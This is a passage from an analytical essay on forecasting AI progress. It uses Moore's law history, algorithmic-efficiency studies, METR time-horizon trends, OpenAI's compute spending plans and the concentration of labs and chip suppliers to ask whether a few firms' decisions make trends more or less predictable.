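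*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at the two companies, describes how Moore used it to push development, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies supplied better materials and machines. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the national and later the international roadmaps, with targets and dates for the whole industry.

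The historian Cyrus Mody, writing in IEEE Spectrum, explains why suppliers needed such a target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, so a change to one affects the companies responsible for the steps before and after it. These companies have to start work long before the chip exists, often without knowing exactly what the others are doing. A common schedule lets them prepare for the same generation of chips. Executives feel bound to the schedule because they believe their partners and competitors are bound to it too.

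If this account is right, a dominant firm can make a trend more regular, since Intel had the motive and the influence to set the pace for the industry. But the history of Moore's law supports that idea less well than one might expect.

Moore's curve was fairly regular before it became a target. Moore later recalled that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. Among 43 memory chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, transistor density doubled about every 26 months, and that rate accounted for 76 percent of the variation. The national roadmap began only in the early 1990s, so it can't explain the regularity for most of that period, although engineers had been treating the pace as a law since about the mid-1980s.

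Some of the early regularity also came from the choice of data. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only products that came close to what was technically possible, and he couldn't find any from those years. Two years later Robert Noyce, another founder of Intel, published the same graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* without that qualification. Readers saw almost two decades of unbroken growth. The line would have looked much less straight if it had included ordinary chips from the missing years.

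A target should also pull a series back to its earlier path after a shock, but the record shows little sign of that. Moore had expected the slowdown after 1975 to take about five years, because a new kind of memory chip still promised gains from clever layout. Those chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost at once. Five more years of annual doubling would have produced chips with up to about six times as many components. The industry didn't make up the difference but continued from a lower level at roughly the slope Moore had predicted, which is how Farmer and Lafond's equation treats a shock. However, this happened before companies were using Moore's law for planning.

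Chipmakers were using the industry roadmap in the 1990s, and the pace changed anyway. New generations of manufacturing process had been arriving about every three years, but in the second half of the decade they arrived about every two. The 1994 roadmap scheduled the 180-nanometre generation for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved it to 1999 to keep up with the companies. Since each generation fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area, this was an upward slope shock that raised the growth in transistor density from new processes from about 26 to 41 percent a year.

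On at least two occasions, firms missed the schedule but the trend continued. The first was the 64K generation of memory chips, around 1980. Most American makers tried to build in techniques needed for the following generation, and ran late. In earlier years this would have delayed the entire generation. But Japanese companies had been catching up through a joint research programme, supported by a quarter of a billion dollars from their government. They adapted their existing designs and delivered on time, almost two years ahead of most of the Americans. By 1983 they had three quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

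The second was Intel's own failure. Intel had planned to make 10-nanometre chips from about 2016 but didn't ship them in volume until 2019. TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre chips, which have a similar density, in 2018. The industry therefore reached that density about two years after Intel's original date instead of three.

Both times, a competitor with a different technical approach kept the curve going. The target did little to help the firms that had fallen behind, even the company that had done most to promote it. Moore's law is therefore better evidence for the previous explanation than for this one. The curve's continuation also depended on luck, because another firm happened to be ready. The Japanese firms were ready partly because of a government decision that nobody could have predicted from a chip curve.

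AI has no official roadmap, but Becker believes that faith in straight trend lines drives the goals and forecasts of the major AI companies. Data centres, power supplies and chips must be ordered well in advance, so a shared expectation about growth could help coordinate suppliers, as it did for semiconductors. But firms that plan around the same expectation will also revise their plans together. In the variance formula, a shared target reduces the noise at each firm and raises the correlation between firms. The trend may therefore look very steady for years and then change at all the firms at the same time.

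### Many small steps within each firm

A large lab employs hundreds of researchers who work on different parts of the same system. If each contributes small improvements, the law of large numbers can apply within a single company, so the number of companies matters little. McNerney and colleagues' model of cost curves works this way, provided that no single component dominates.

Research on algorithms offers a test, because it can measure how much each improvement contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs how much less compute language models needed by 2023 to reach a given performance, compared with the LSTM, the type of network that came before the transformer. The total is a factor of about 3,360. Two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale:

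- The switch from LSTMs to transformers saved a factor of 352.
- A better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of training data saved a further factor of 3.7. The older rule, which is known as Kaplan scaling, used too little data. The newer one is called Chinchilla scaling.

All the other improvements in the reconstruction together contributed a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes the researchers tested, including the transformer, gives 21.7, but a small model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

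This is far from an average over many small steps, and both of the large steps came from the same company. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind, which Google owns, published the Chinchilla rule in 2022.

However, the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards. As the researchers trained larger models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of about 8 to 29, and they assumed it would keep growing at the same rate up to the compute budgets of 2023. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in scaling is a quarter larger or smaller than measured. The total excludes better training data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into pieces for the model), and everything after 2023. An earlier study had put the total gain at 22,000,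 and many small innovations could explain part of the difference.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a much lower estimate for the transformer. It compares the predicted performance of transformers and other networks with the same size and amount of data, and finds an advantage equivalent to about 7 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is 20 percent of the algorithmic gains over nine years, whereas the later reconstruction attributes 72 percent to the switch. The study notes that its figure may be too low if transformers also made it easier to use large amounts of compute, and the later experiments suggest they did. Even on the lower estimate, the transformer was worth nearly two years of the whole field's algorithmic progress.

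If the gains were so concentrated, the transformer's growing advantage could explain why there was no obvious jump in 2017. Google published the design that year, but developers got a little more of the benefit each time they trained a larger model, and compute for notable models was growing by a steady 4.1 times a year. Algorithmic progress may therefore have been smooth mainly because compute grew smoothly.

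That would make a slope shock in compute more damaging. In the reconstruction, the efficiency of transformers relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year while compute grows by a factor of 4.1. If compute only doubled each year, efficiency would grow by about 27 percent under the same relationship. Combined progress relative to the LSTM would slow from a factor of 6.7 a year to about 2.5. Someone who extrapolated the compute and algorithmic trends independently would miss the slowdown in efficiency growth.

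The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers might all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency grows exponentially relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against the ordinary transformer is zero. A forecaster using the LSTM baseline could therefore find a steady exponential trend in algorithmic progress during years in which nobody invented anything.

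Small steps may still matter in ways that these measurements leave out. Some changes barely reduce the compute a model needs but make its training more stable, and others let training run faster or across more chips. Labs couldn't train very large models without them. It's plausible that this engineering work is spread over many people and averages out, which would help explain why compute has grown so steadily. But that is a guess, and for the algorithms themselves, the evidence is against progress coming from many small steps.

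### The record of straight lines

Becker's defence of extrapolation relies only on how often straight lines have been more accurate than people's guesses, not on any of these mechanisms. His favourite working assumption, which he doesn't think is literally true, is that AI improves at a similar rate in all kinds of work, though it may be much better at some than at others. Two of his colleagues at METR measured time horizons in several domains and found roughly this pattern. For example, models were far behind at operating a computer by looking at the screen, but were improving there about as fast as elsewhere. Becker's starting guess is that abilities such as writing and research judgement also double every three to seven months.

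People who expected the METR trend to flatten have already been wrong once. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Wharton team fitted several curves to the data in early 2026 and concluded that growth would probably level off. The next model released was well above their forecast.

There is some disagreement about whether the line is straight, however, because progress seems to have sped up around 2024. Many people attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Becker is sceptical and suggests other causes. The test tasks may have become more like the ones that labs train on, so that scores rise faster than general ability. Some of the harder tasks also suit AI systems unusually well, because the model can check its score as often as needed. The speed-up may also be due to chance. He writes that the trend rests on only about 20 effective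 data points, which is too few to tell a real break from noise. Chance becomes a less likely explanation, though, as more models come out.

Suppose that 20 evenly spaced points scatter independently around a line, and a forecaster suspects that the slope changed in the middle. The uncertainty of a fitted slope shrinks with the number of points raised to the power 3/2, so the slope of each half is 2.8 times as uncertain as the slope of the full line, and the difference between the two halves' slopes is 4 times as uncertain. The forecaster may therefore know the average growth rate quite precisely and still be unable to say whether it changed. For the same reason, 20 points can't show either that a lab's decision bent the curve or that the curve is immune to such decisions.

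Becker calls his essay illustrative and says it doesn't provide much direct evidence for straight lines. He also allows that companies' choices could affect the trend. If reinforcement learning did speed up progress, he suggests, then progress comes from two stages of training. Pre-training, the first and most general stage, improves models at everything. Later training improves them at whatever the companies choose to pay for, which so far has mostly been software engineering and AI research. If they chose something else, a curve that measures programming tasks would bend even if AI as a whole kept improving at the same pace.

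## The case for forecasting from the deciders' own plans

If a few companies choose how fast compute grows, concentration could make forecasting easier, because a forecaster can try to find out what they have chosen. The press reports the largest labs' spending plans several times a year, whereas nobody could collect the budgets of ten thousand small firms. In the variance formula, *s* is the typical gap between a lab's compute and the forecast for it. A forecaster who knows the labs' plans can reduce *s* even if the labs behave as erratically as before. Halving *s* halves the noise in the five-lab total if the correlation stays the same.

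The most developed example is the forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which replaces the old compute trend with OpenAI's budget.

### From one company's budget to a capability forecast

Whitfill and colleagues needed a way to turn spending into time horizons. Their model covers R&D compute, meaning training plus experiments, and excludes the compute that serves customers. It works like this:

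1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, which measures how much further better algorithms make that compute go. Let *ε* be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when this product rises by 1 percent. The horizon then grows at *ε* times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. More experiments raise it, and it falls as *A* rises, because ideas get harder to find.
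3. That ratio settles down only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, so *A* ends up growing at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*. While compute grows as fast as it does now, most of this adjustment takes months.
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of the horizon = *ε*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of R&D compute.

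Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so *ε* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute (on a logarithmic scale) halves the growth rate of the horizon. METR's time horizon had been doubling every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). After such a slowdown, it would double every 14 months (1.8-fold growth a year).

The assumption most open to doubt is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour counts, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Labour has almost half the weight of compute there, so if compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, research labour would have to grow 5.5-fold a year to fully make up for the halving. Hiring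 people can't increase labour that fast, but using AI systems to do research might.

### How well the evidence fits the model

The model implies that if algorithms stay the same, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

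They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The R² was 0.906, where 1 would mean that every combination followed a straight line with the same slope. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text whatever their size, so the balance between model size and data varied, and that balance affects how efficiently training uses compute. When the researchers counted only the compute that an efficient training run would have needed for the same result, the R² rose to 0.949.

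The fitted slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. A separate estimate of *λ*/*β* for OpenAI is about 0.95. Multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives 0.89, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as R&D compute. The two did grow at nearly the same rate at OpenAI between 2018 and 2025, which gives the calculation some support.

Still, two model families are not much evidence, and other theories could also predict a straight line. A curve that flattens fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. OpenAI's planned slowdown delays the forecast date for one-week tasks by two years with the straight line and by seven years with the curve.

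### One plan bends the whole curve

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of future compute on an OpenAI projection that The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute would grow after 2030 at the rate planned between 2029 and 2030. In their forecast, the planned slowdown in compute growth from about 2028 delays AI's ability to complete one-month tasks by four years, to 2033, at 50 percent reliability, and by seven years at 80 percent.

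The delay is longer at 80 percent because models reach any given task length later at that standard, so more doublings remain when compute growth slows. If the doubling time went from 7 to 14 months, each remaining doubling would add 7 months to the delay. A planned slowdown therefore hardly affects milestones that are already close.

Every date after 2028 therefore depends on a few figures in one company's plan, especially the growth it expects in a single year, 2029 to 2030. The forecast still relies on trend extrapolation for the growth of compute per dollar, the link between compute and horizons, and everything after 2030.

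Applying OpenAI's plan to the whole field requires a further assumption, because METR's trend follows the best models from any lab. If Anthropic or Google kept increasing its compute at the old pace, the trend would follow that company's models, and OpenAI's slowdown would matter much less. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI because it had the most available data, and they call the scenario primarily illustrative. A proper forecast from plans would need the plans of every lab that could take the lead.

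### Building times

Lead times, the delays between planning an AI project and deploying the resulting model, are another reason to expect a slowdown, regardless of any company's budget. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how they increase with project size.

| What the lab has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
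| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are so uncertain. Epoch AI expects them to fund one step, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between steps.

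OpenAI had compute worth over $15 billion in 2025, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times push the date to about 2035. Reaching a trillion dollars takes just over five 2.2-fold increases, each of which would take a year at the present pace. If lead times grow by a year with every tenfold increase in compute, each 2.2-fold increase takes about four months longer than the one before, because it is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. By this rough calculation, the extra waiting adds up to about five years.

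The estimate is very uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the typical one to two years. The slowdown applies to a lab's total compute, and a lab can keep its largest training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a bigger share. So far OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the estimate assumed. Epoch AI put it at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, and 2.2-fold growth would bring it to about $29 billion a year later. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

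Lead times also affect how far ahead a forecaster can rely on plans. A data centre that takes two years to build must be started by 2026 to open in 2028. Over those two years, a list of sites under construction gives something close to an upper limit on world compute, because projects can run late but few new ones can be finished in time. The limit is weaker for a single lab, which can rent capacity from a rival, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. As projects grow and take longer to build, the list should be useful for forecasting further ahead.

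### How accurate OpenAI's plans have been

Several versions of OpenAI's spending plans have become public, and they differ widely. In September 2025 the company expected to spend $350 billion renting servers through 2030. Reuters' *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (2025) reported a further $100 billion that month. By July 2026 the projection was $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan warns that this last figure may cover some infrastructure that the others leave out.

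The long-run total has therefore almost doubled in less than a year. Whether this undermines a forecast like Whitfill and colleagues' depends on how much it changes the growth rate. The table shows the constant yearly growth that each total given in 2026 implies, assuming it covers 2026 to 2030 and starts from Brockman's $50 billion.

| Planned spending through 2030 | Implied growth in spending per year |
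|---|---|
| $600 billion (February 2026) | 1.45× |
| $750 billion (July 2026) | 1.57× |
| $856 billion (July 2026 presentation) | 1.64× |

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, even the largest plan implies that OpenAI's compute grows only about 2.1-fold a year, compared with about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If spending grows faster at first, it has to grow more slowly later to stay within the planned total.

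OpenAI's compute spending rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate from $50 billion in 2026, the total through 2030 would be about $4 trillion, nearly five times the largest plan. The revisions have closed little of that gap. Even if they made OpenAI's compute in every later year twice what it would otherwise have been, and time horizons were by then doubling once a year, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2032 instead of 2033. That is still three years later than on the old trend.

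But the later years of a plan may look slow only because the company hasn't yet decided what to buy. Forecasts for individual years have changed a lot as those years approached. The table shows OpenAI's expected cash burn, which is how much more cash goes out than comes in. The first three columns of forecasts come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the last from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

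| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7bn | $9bn | $8bn | – |
| 2026 | $8bn | $17bn | $25bn | $45bn |
| 2027 | $20bn | $35bn | $57bn | $40bn |

The forecasts for 2025 were close. The first forecast for 2026 was too low by a factor of more than five, and even the one made early in 2026 was far off.

Cash burn exaggerates such errors because it is the difference between two much larger amounts. Adding revenue back gives a rough figure for total cash spending. In early 2026 OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion that year, which implied spending of about $55 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company now expects revenue of $35 billion, which implies spending of about $80 billion, or 45 percent above the plan. The estimate for 2027 has also risen, from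 $119 billion to $145 billion, but the planned growth between the two years has fallen from a factor of 2.2 to 1.8.

A straight-line extrapolation predicted 2026 at least as well as OpenAI's plan did. Extending the previous year's growth gives compute spending of about $43 billion, 15 percent below Brockman's figure, while the company's plan for total spending was about 31 percent too low. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers compute and the other all spending, and Brockman's figure is itself a forecast. But it gives no reason to prefer OpenAI's budget to the trend one year ahead. The case for using plans depends on the later years, for which the plan and the trend differ by trillions of dollars and nobody can yet check which is right.

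### Why companies miss their plans

Some errors come from misjudging demand. According to The Decoder, demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services exceeded the company's expectations in 2025, so it had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice. OpenAI describes its plans as conditional. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals", so such a plan is partly a sales forecast. In *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*, published in *The Information*, Peers doubted that anyone could take revenue forecasts for 2030 seriously. OpenAI's forecast was $284 billion at the time, and the figure in the July presentation was $350 billion.

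Companies also have reasons to tailor their numbers to their audience. A huge figure may persuade suppliers to expand, and a smaller one may calm investors. Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion in computing deals over eight years. Three months later, the company gave investors a target of $600 billion by 2030, which looked like restraint. The $856 billion appeared in a presentation for a computing deal. These figures cover different periods and categories, so they don't prove that OpenAI was exaggerating to anyone, but a forecaster who relied on only one could have been badly misled.

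Signed contracts are better evidence than targets. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and got $614 billion through 2030 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). That is 72 percent of the largest plan, and it assumes that every project goes ahead on time. Moerdler projects that yearly payments will peak at $184 billion in 2031.

A contract doesn't guarantee working computers either. OpenAI has agreed to take six gigawatts of data-centre capacity from Oracle, but most of it is still in development, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity has to grow 2.5-fold a year. Outside estimates put OpenAI at five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, which gives forecasters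 an interim figure to check progress against.

Money could run short before the buildings are finished. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and in December it was still trying to complete a reduced funding round of $20 billion. Reading several labs' plans gives little protection against this risk, because if investors lost confidence, all the plans would be wrong in the same direction.

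Labs may also base their plans on the trend itself, as Becker believes the major AI companies do when they set goals. The plans would then add little to what the curve already shows. This worry applies mostly to plans for the next year or two. OpenAI's later figures depart so far from the old growth rate that they must reflect some other judgement, whether about money, power or demand.

Major milestones may also arrive before any slowdown takes effect, as Becker (writing as joelbkr) is now inclined to think. Whether they do depends on the pace of progress until then. Over the two years before a slowdown in 2028, a time horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. At the faster pace, models could reach one-month tasks before OpenAI's spending plans for 2029 had any effect.

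## How few deciders there are and how independently they act

The number of deciders depends on which decision we ask about. A frontier lab decides how much compute to use, but it usually rents the chips from a cloud company. Another company designed those chips, and TSMC in Taiwan probably made them, with lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build.

### Concentration at each layer

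The table lists the largest deciders at seven layers. The last column gives 1/*H*, the effective number of equal-sized deciders, for the whole layer. "Up to" marks a figure calculated as if everyone outside the named group were tiny.

| Decision | Main deciders | Share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute to use for frontier AI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | 38% of working AI compute, end of 2025 | Up to 31 |
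| How many AI chips to own | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% of AI compute, end of 2025 (63% in early 2024) | Up to 9 |
| Which AI chips to design and sell | Nvidia, Google | Over 66% and about 20% of AI compute, end of 2025 | About 2 |
| How much high-bandwidth memory to make | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 2.6 |
| How many leading-edge chips to make | TSMC | About 90% of output, 2025 | 1.2 |
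| How many of the most advanced lithography machines to build | ASML | 100% | 1 |
| Which exports to license | The US government, with some allies | 28% of AI compute since 2022 went to other countries | 1 |

The figure for the five hyperscalers' share of ownership comes from Epoch AI, which in another summary put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. The level is therefore uncertain by a few points, but the direction is the same. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly in its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute. That may change, since Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the labs are becoming hyperscalers themselves.

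Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025, but those chips provide over 66 percent of computing capacity because they are more powerful on average (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Its customers are concentrated too. The five hyperscalers accounted for slightly more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes about 21 percent of the 2025 total to Microsoft alone.

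The press often quotes a lower share for TSMC than the 90 percent in the table, which is Epoch AI's estimate for only the advanced processes that AI chips need. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives an estimate by the research firm TrendForce, which covers contract chipmakers' revenue from every kind of chip, including old and simple ones. Even on this broader measure, TSMC is about twelve times as large as the runner-up, Samsung, which had 5.9 percent according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). China's SMIC had 5.4 percent.

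High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor, is the only layer in the table where concentration has recently fallen. The shares in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) imply that the effective number of makers rose from 2.4 to 2.6 between the first and second quarters of 2026, because SK hynix's share dropped from 58 to 50 percent.

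Export licensing is different because a government can forbid sales but doesn't produce anything. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises customs data showing that, since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. American export rules can therefore directly affect only the 28 percent outside the United States, and don't fully control even that. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The United States also depends on allies such as the Netherlands to control the equipment that chip factories need.

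The evidence that a few deciders set the main series is good, but it is much stronger for the suppliers than for the labs. A lab has four large rivals and dozens of smaller ones, whereas TSMC has no rival of comparable size.

### Most AI compute is outside the frontier labs

The five labs' 38 percent share is calculated by dividing the 6.1 million H100-equivalents they used at the end of 2025 by the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were working worldwide. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but customers need time to install them, so Epoch AI assumed a delay of one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million would have been working, and the five labs' share would rise to 51 percent.

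The estimate also leaves out most of the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Counting it would add about 25 percent to each of those labs' totals and raise the five-lab share to 43 percent with the shorter delay or 57 percent with the longer one. The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half. The shorter delay is plausible because the cloud company CoreWeave said it took about three months to install chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But the delay could be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips.

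Some of the remaining compute serves smaller developers and people who run open-weight models. Much of it is unrelated to chatbots. In mid-2025, Meta used about half its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and Google says that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

Google and Meta also show that using compute differs from controlling it. Google DeepMind used about 10 percent of the world's working AI compute, but its parent company controls about 25 percent. Counting labs therefore leaves out decisions made by parent companies, such as a cut in Google's chip orders, which would affect DeepMind, Google's search engine and advertising, and customers such as Anthropic.

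This spare capacity makes the labs' compute harder to predict from world totals. A lab that wants to grow faster than the chip industry can rent chips that someone else has been using for another purpose. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its compute roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled.

### When the largest labs run out of room

That can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrates the limit by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five.

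The result depends heavily on how fast the world's total computing power grows. It tripled in 2025, but future growth may be slower, because the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

| Years from start | Two labs' share if the world total triples yearly | Share if it grows 2.5-fold yearly |
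|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | No room left |
| 5 | 84% | No room left |

The labs' side of the assumption has held up so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI researcher Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Weighting the two labs by the compute they had at the end of 2025 gives combined spending growth of about 3.4-fold a year. If each dollar also bought 30 percent more compute every year, their compute would grow 4.4-fold a year. But rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which could cancel a year's improvement. Fourfold growth is therefore a reasonable middle value.

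Once two labs use nearly all the AI compute in the world, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs new chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. A rough calculation (4/1.3) puts the yearly increase at about threefold. At that rate, spending would rise from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI considers possible for 2027 to about $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

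It predicts that progress would continue after that point, because even constant spending adds chips every year, newer chips are more powerful, and labs can still find better ways to train models with the compute they have. But compute would grow more slowly than before, without any lab having decided to slow it.

By then, compute would also be far more concentrated at the lab level. If two equal labs shared 80 percent of world compute, the effective number of users would be about 3 instead of up to 31. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* also projected that the leading developers would take a growing share, with the largest two or three at 15 to 20 percent. OpenAI was at about 11 percent at the end of 2025.

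The illustration is itself a trend extrapolation, and it assumes that the owners of the other 80 percent will let the two labs use their chips. Google needs chips for its own frontier lab and its profitable advertising business. If Google and Meta kept their chips for themselves, the two labs would run out of chips to add much sooner.

### Capacity that changes hands

The noise in a total also depends on the correlation between the deciders' choices, which is negative when one firm takes over what another gives up.

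The clearest example in AI is Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1. The data centre, in Memphis, was the largest in the world when xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened it in 2024 to train its own models. The contract also covers part of the newer Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, though it may be paying well above the usual price.

Colossus 1 added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI gave up that capacity while planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its 2025 total. Forecasts based on each lab's past growth would have been badly wrong, in opposite directions, but a forecast of the five labs' combined compute needed no correction. Epoch AI noted in September that SpaceX had since started renting capacity to Google as well.

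The exchange worked because somebody else wanted the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was short of compute in April, even though the hyperscalers expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. During such a shortage, a lab that changes course can quickly find a tenant for its chips, and this substitution protects the compute trend. It would offer little protection if demand fell below supply, because a data centre like Colossus 1 could then stand half empty and the lab's decision would show up in the total.

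Labs can also replace their suppliers, up to a point. OpenAI, which relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed on expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google, and it added CoreWeave as a supplier. If one cloud company stopped building, its customers could turn to another, although they might have to wait.

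In 2026, SK hynix had trouble getting the data signals right in HBM4, its newest memory, so customers took longer to approve it. The company postponed mass production to the third quarter and moved some of its factory capacity to ordinary memory. Samsung had been shipping HBM4 since February. Bernstein analysts estimate that in the third quarter Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM, up 33 percent from the previous quarter, and SK hynix sold $7.6 billion, up 11 percent (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

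By those figures, the two companies' combined sales rose by about 22 percent in three months while the market leader was struggling. The estimates are rough because Bernstein derived them from Korean export statistics. They imply nearly equal sales for the two firms in the second quarter, whereas the market researcher Counterpoint put SK hynix well ahead. Both sources show Samsung catching up, and neither indicates that SK hynix's delay reduced combined sales.

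Labs can switch from Nvidia's chips to TPUs, which protects them against a mistake by Nvidia but not against a shortage of memory. Broadcom, which builds TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, and both need memory from the same three suppliers.

Nobody can replace TSMC or ASML within a few years. But AI companies use only a small part of what TSMC makes, so they can outbid phone makers when capacity is tight. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment. The same four companies took over 90 percent of HBM and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They had almost no other buyers to outbid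 for these, so making more chips required more factories.

### Shocks that reach everyone

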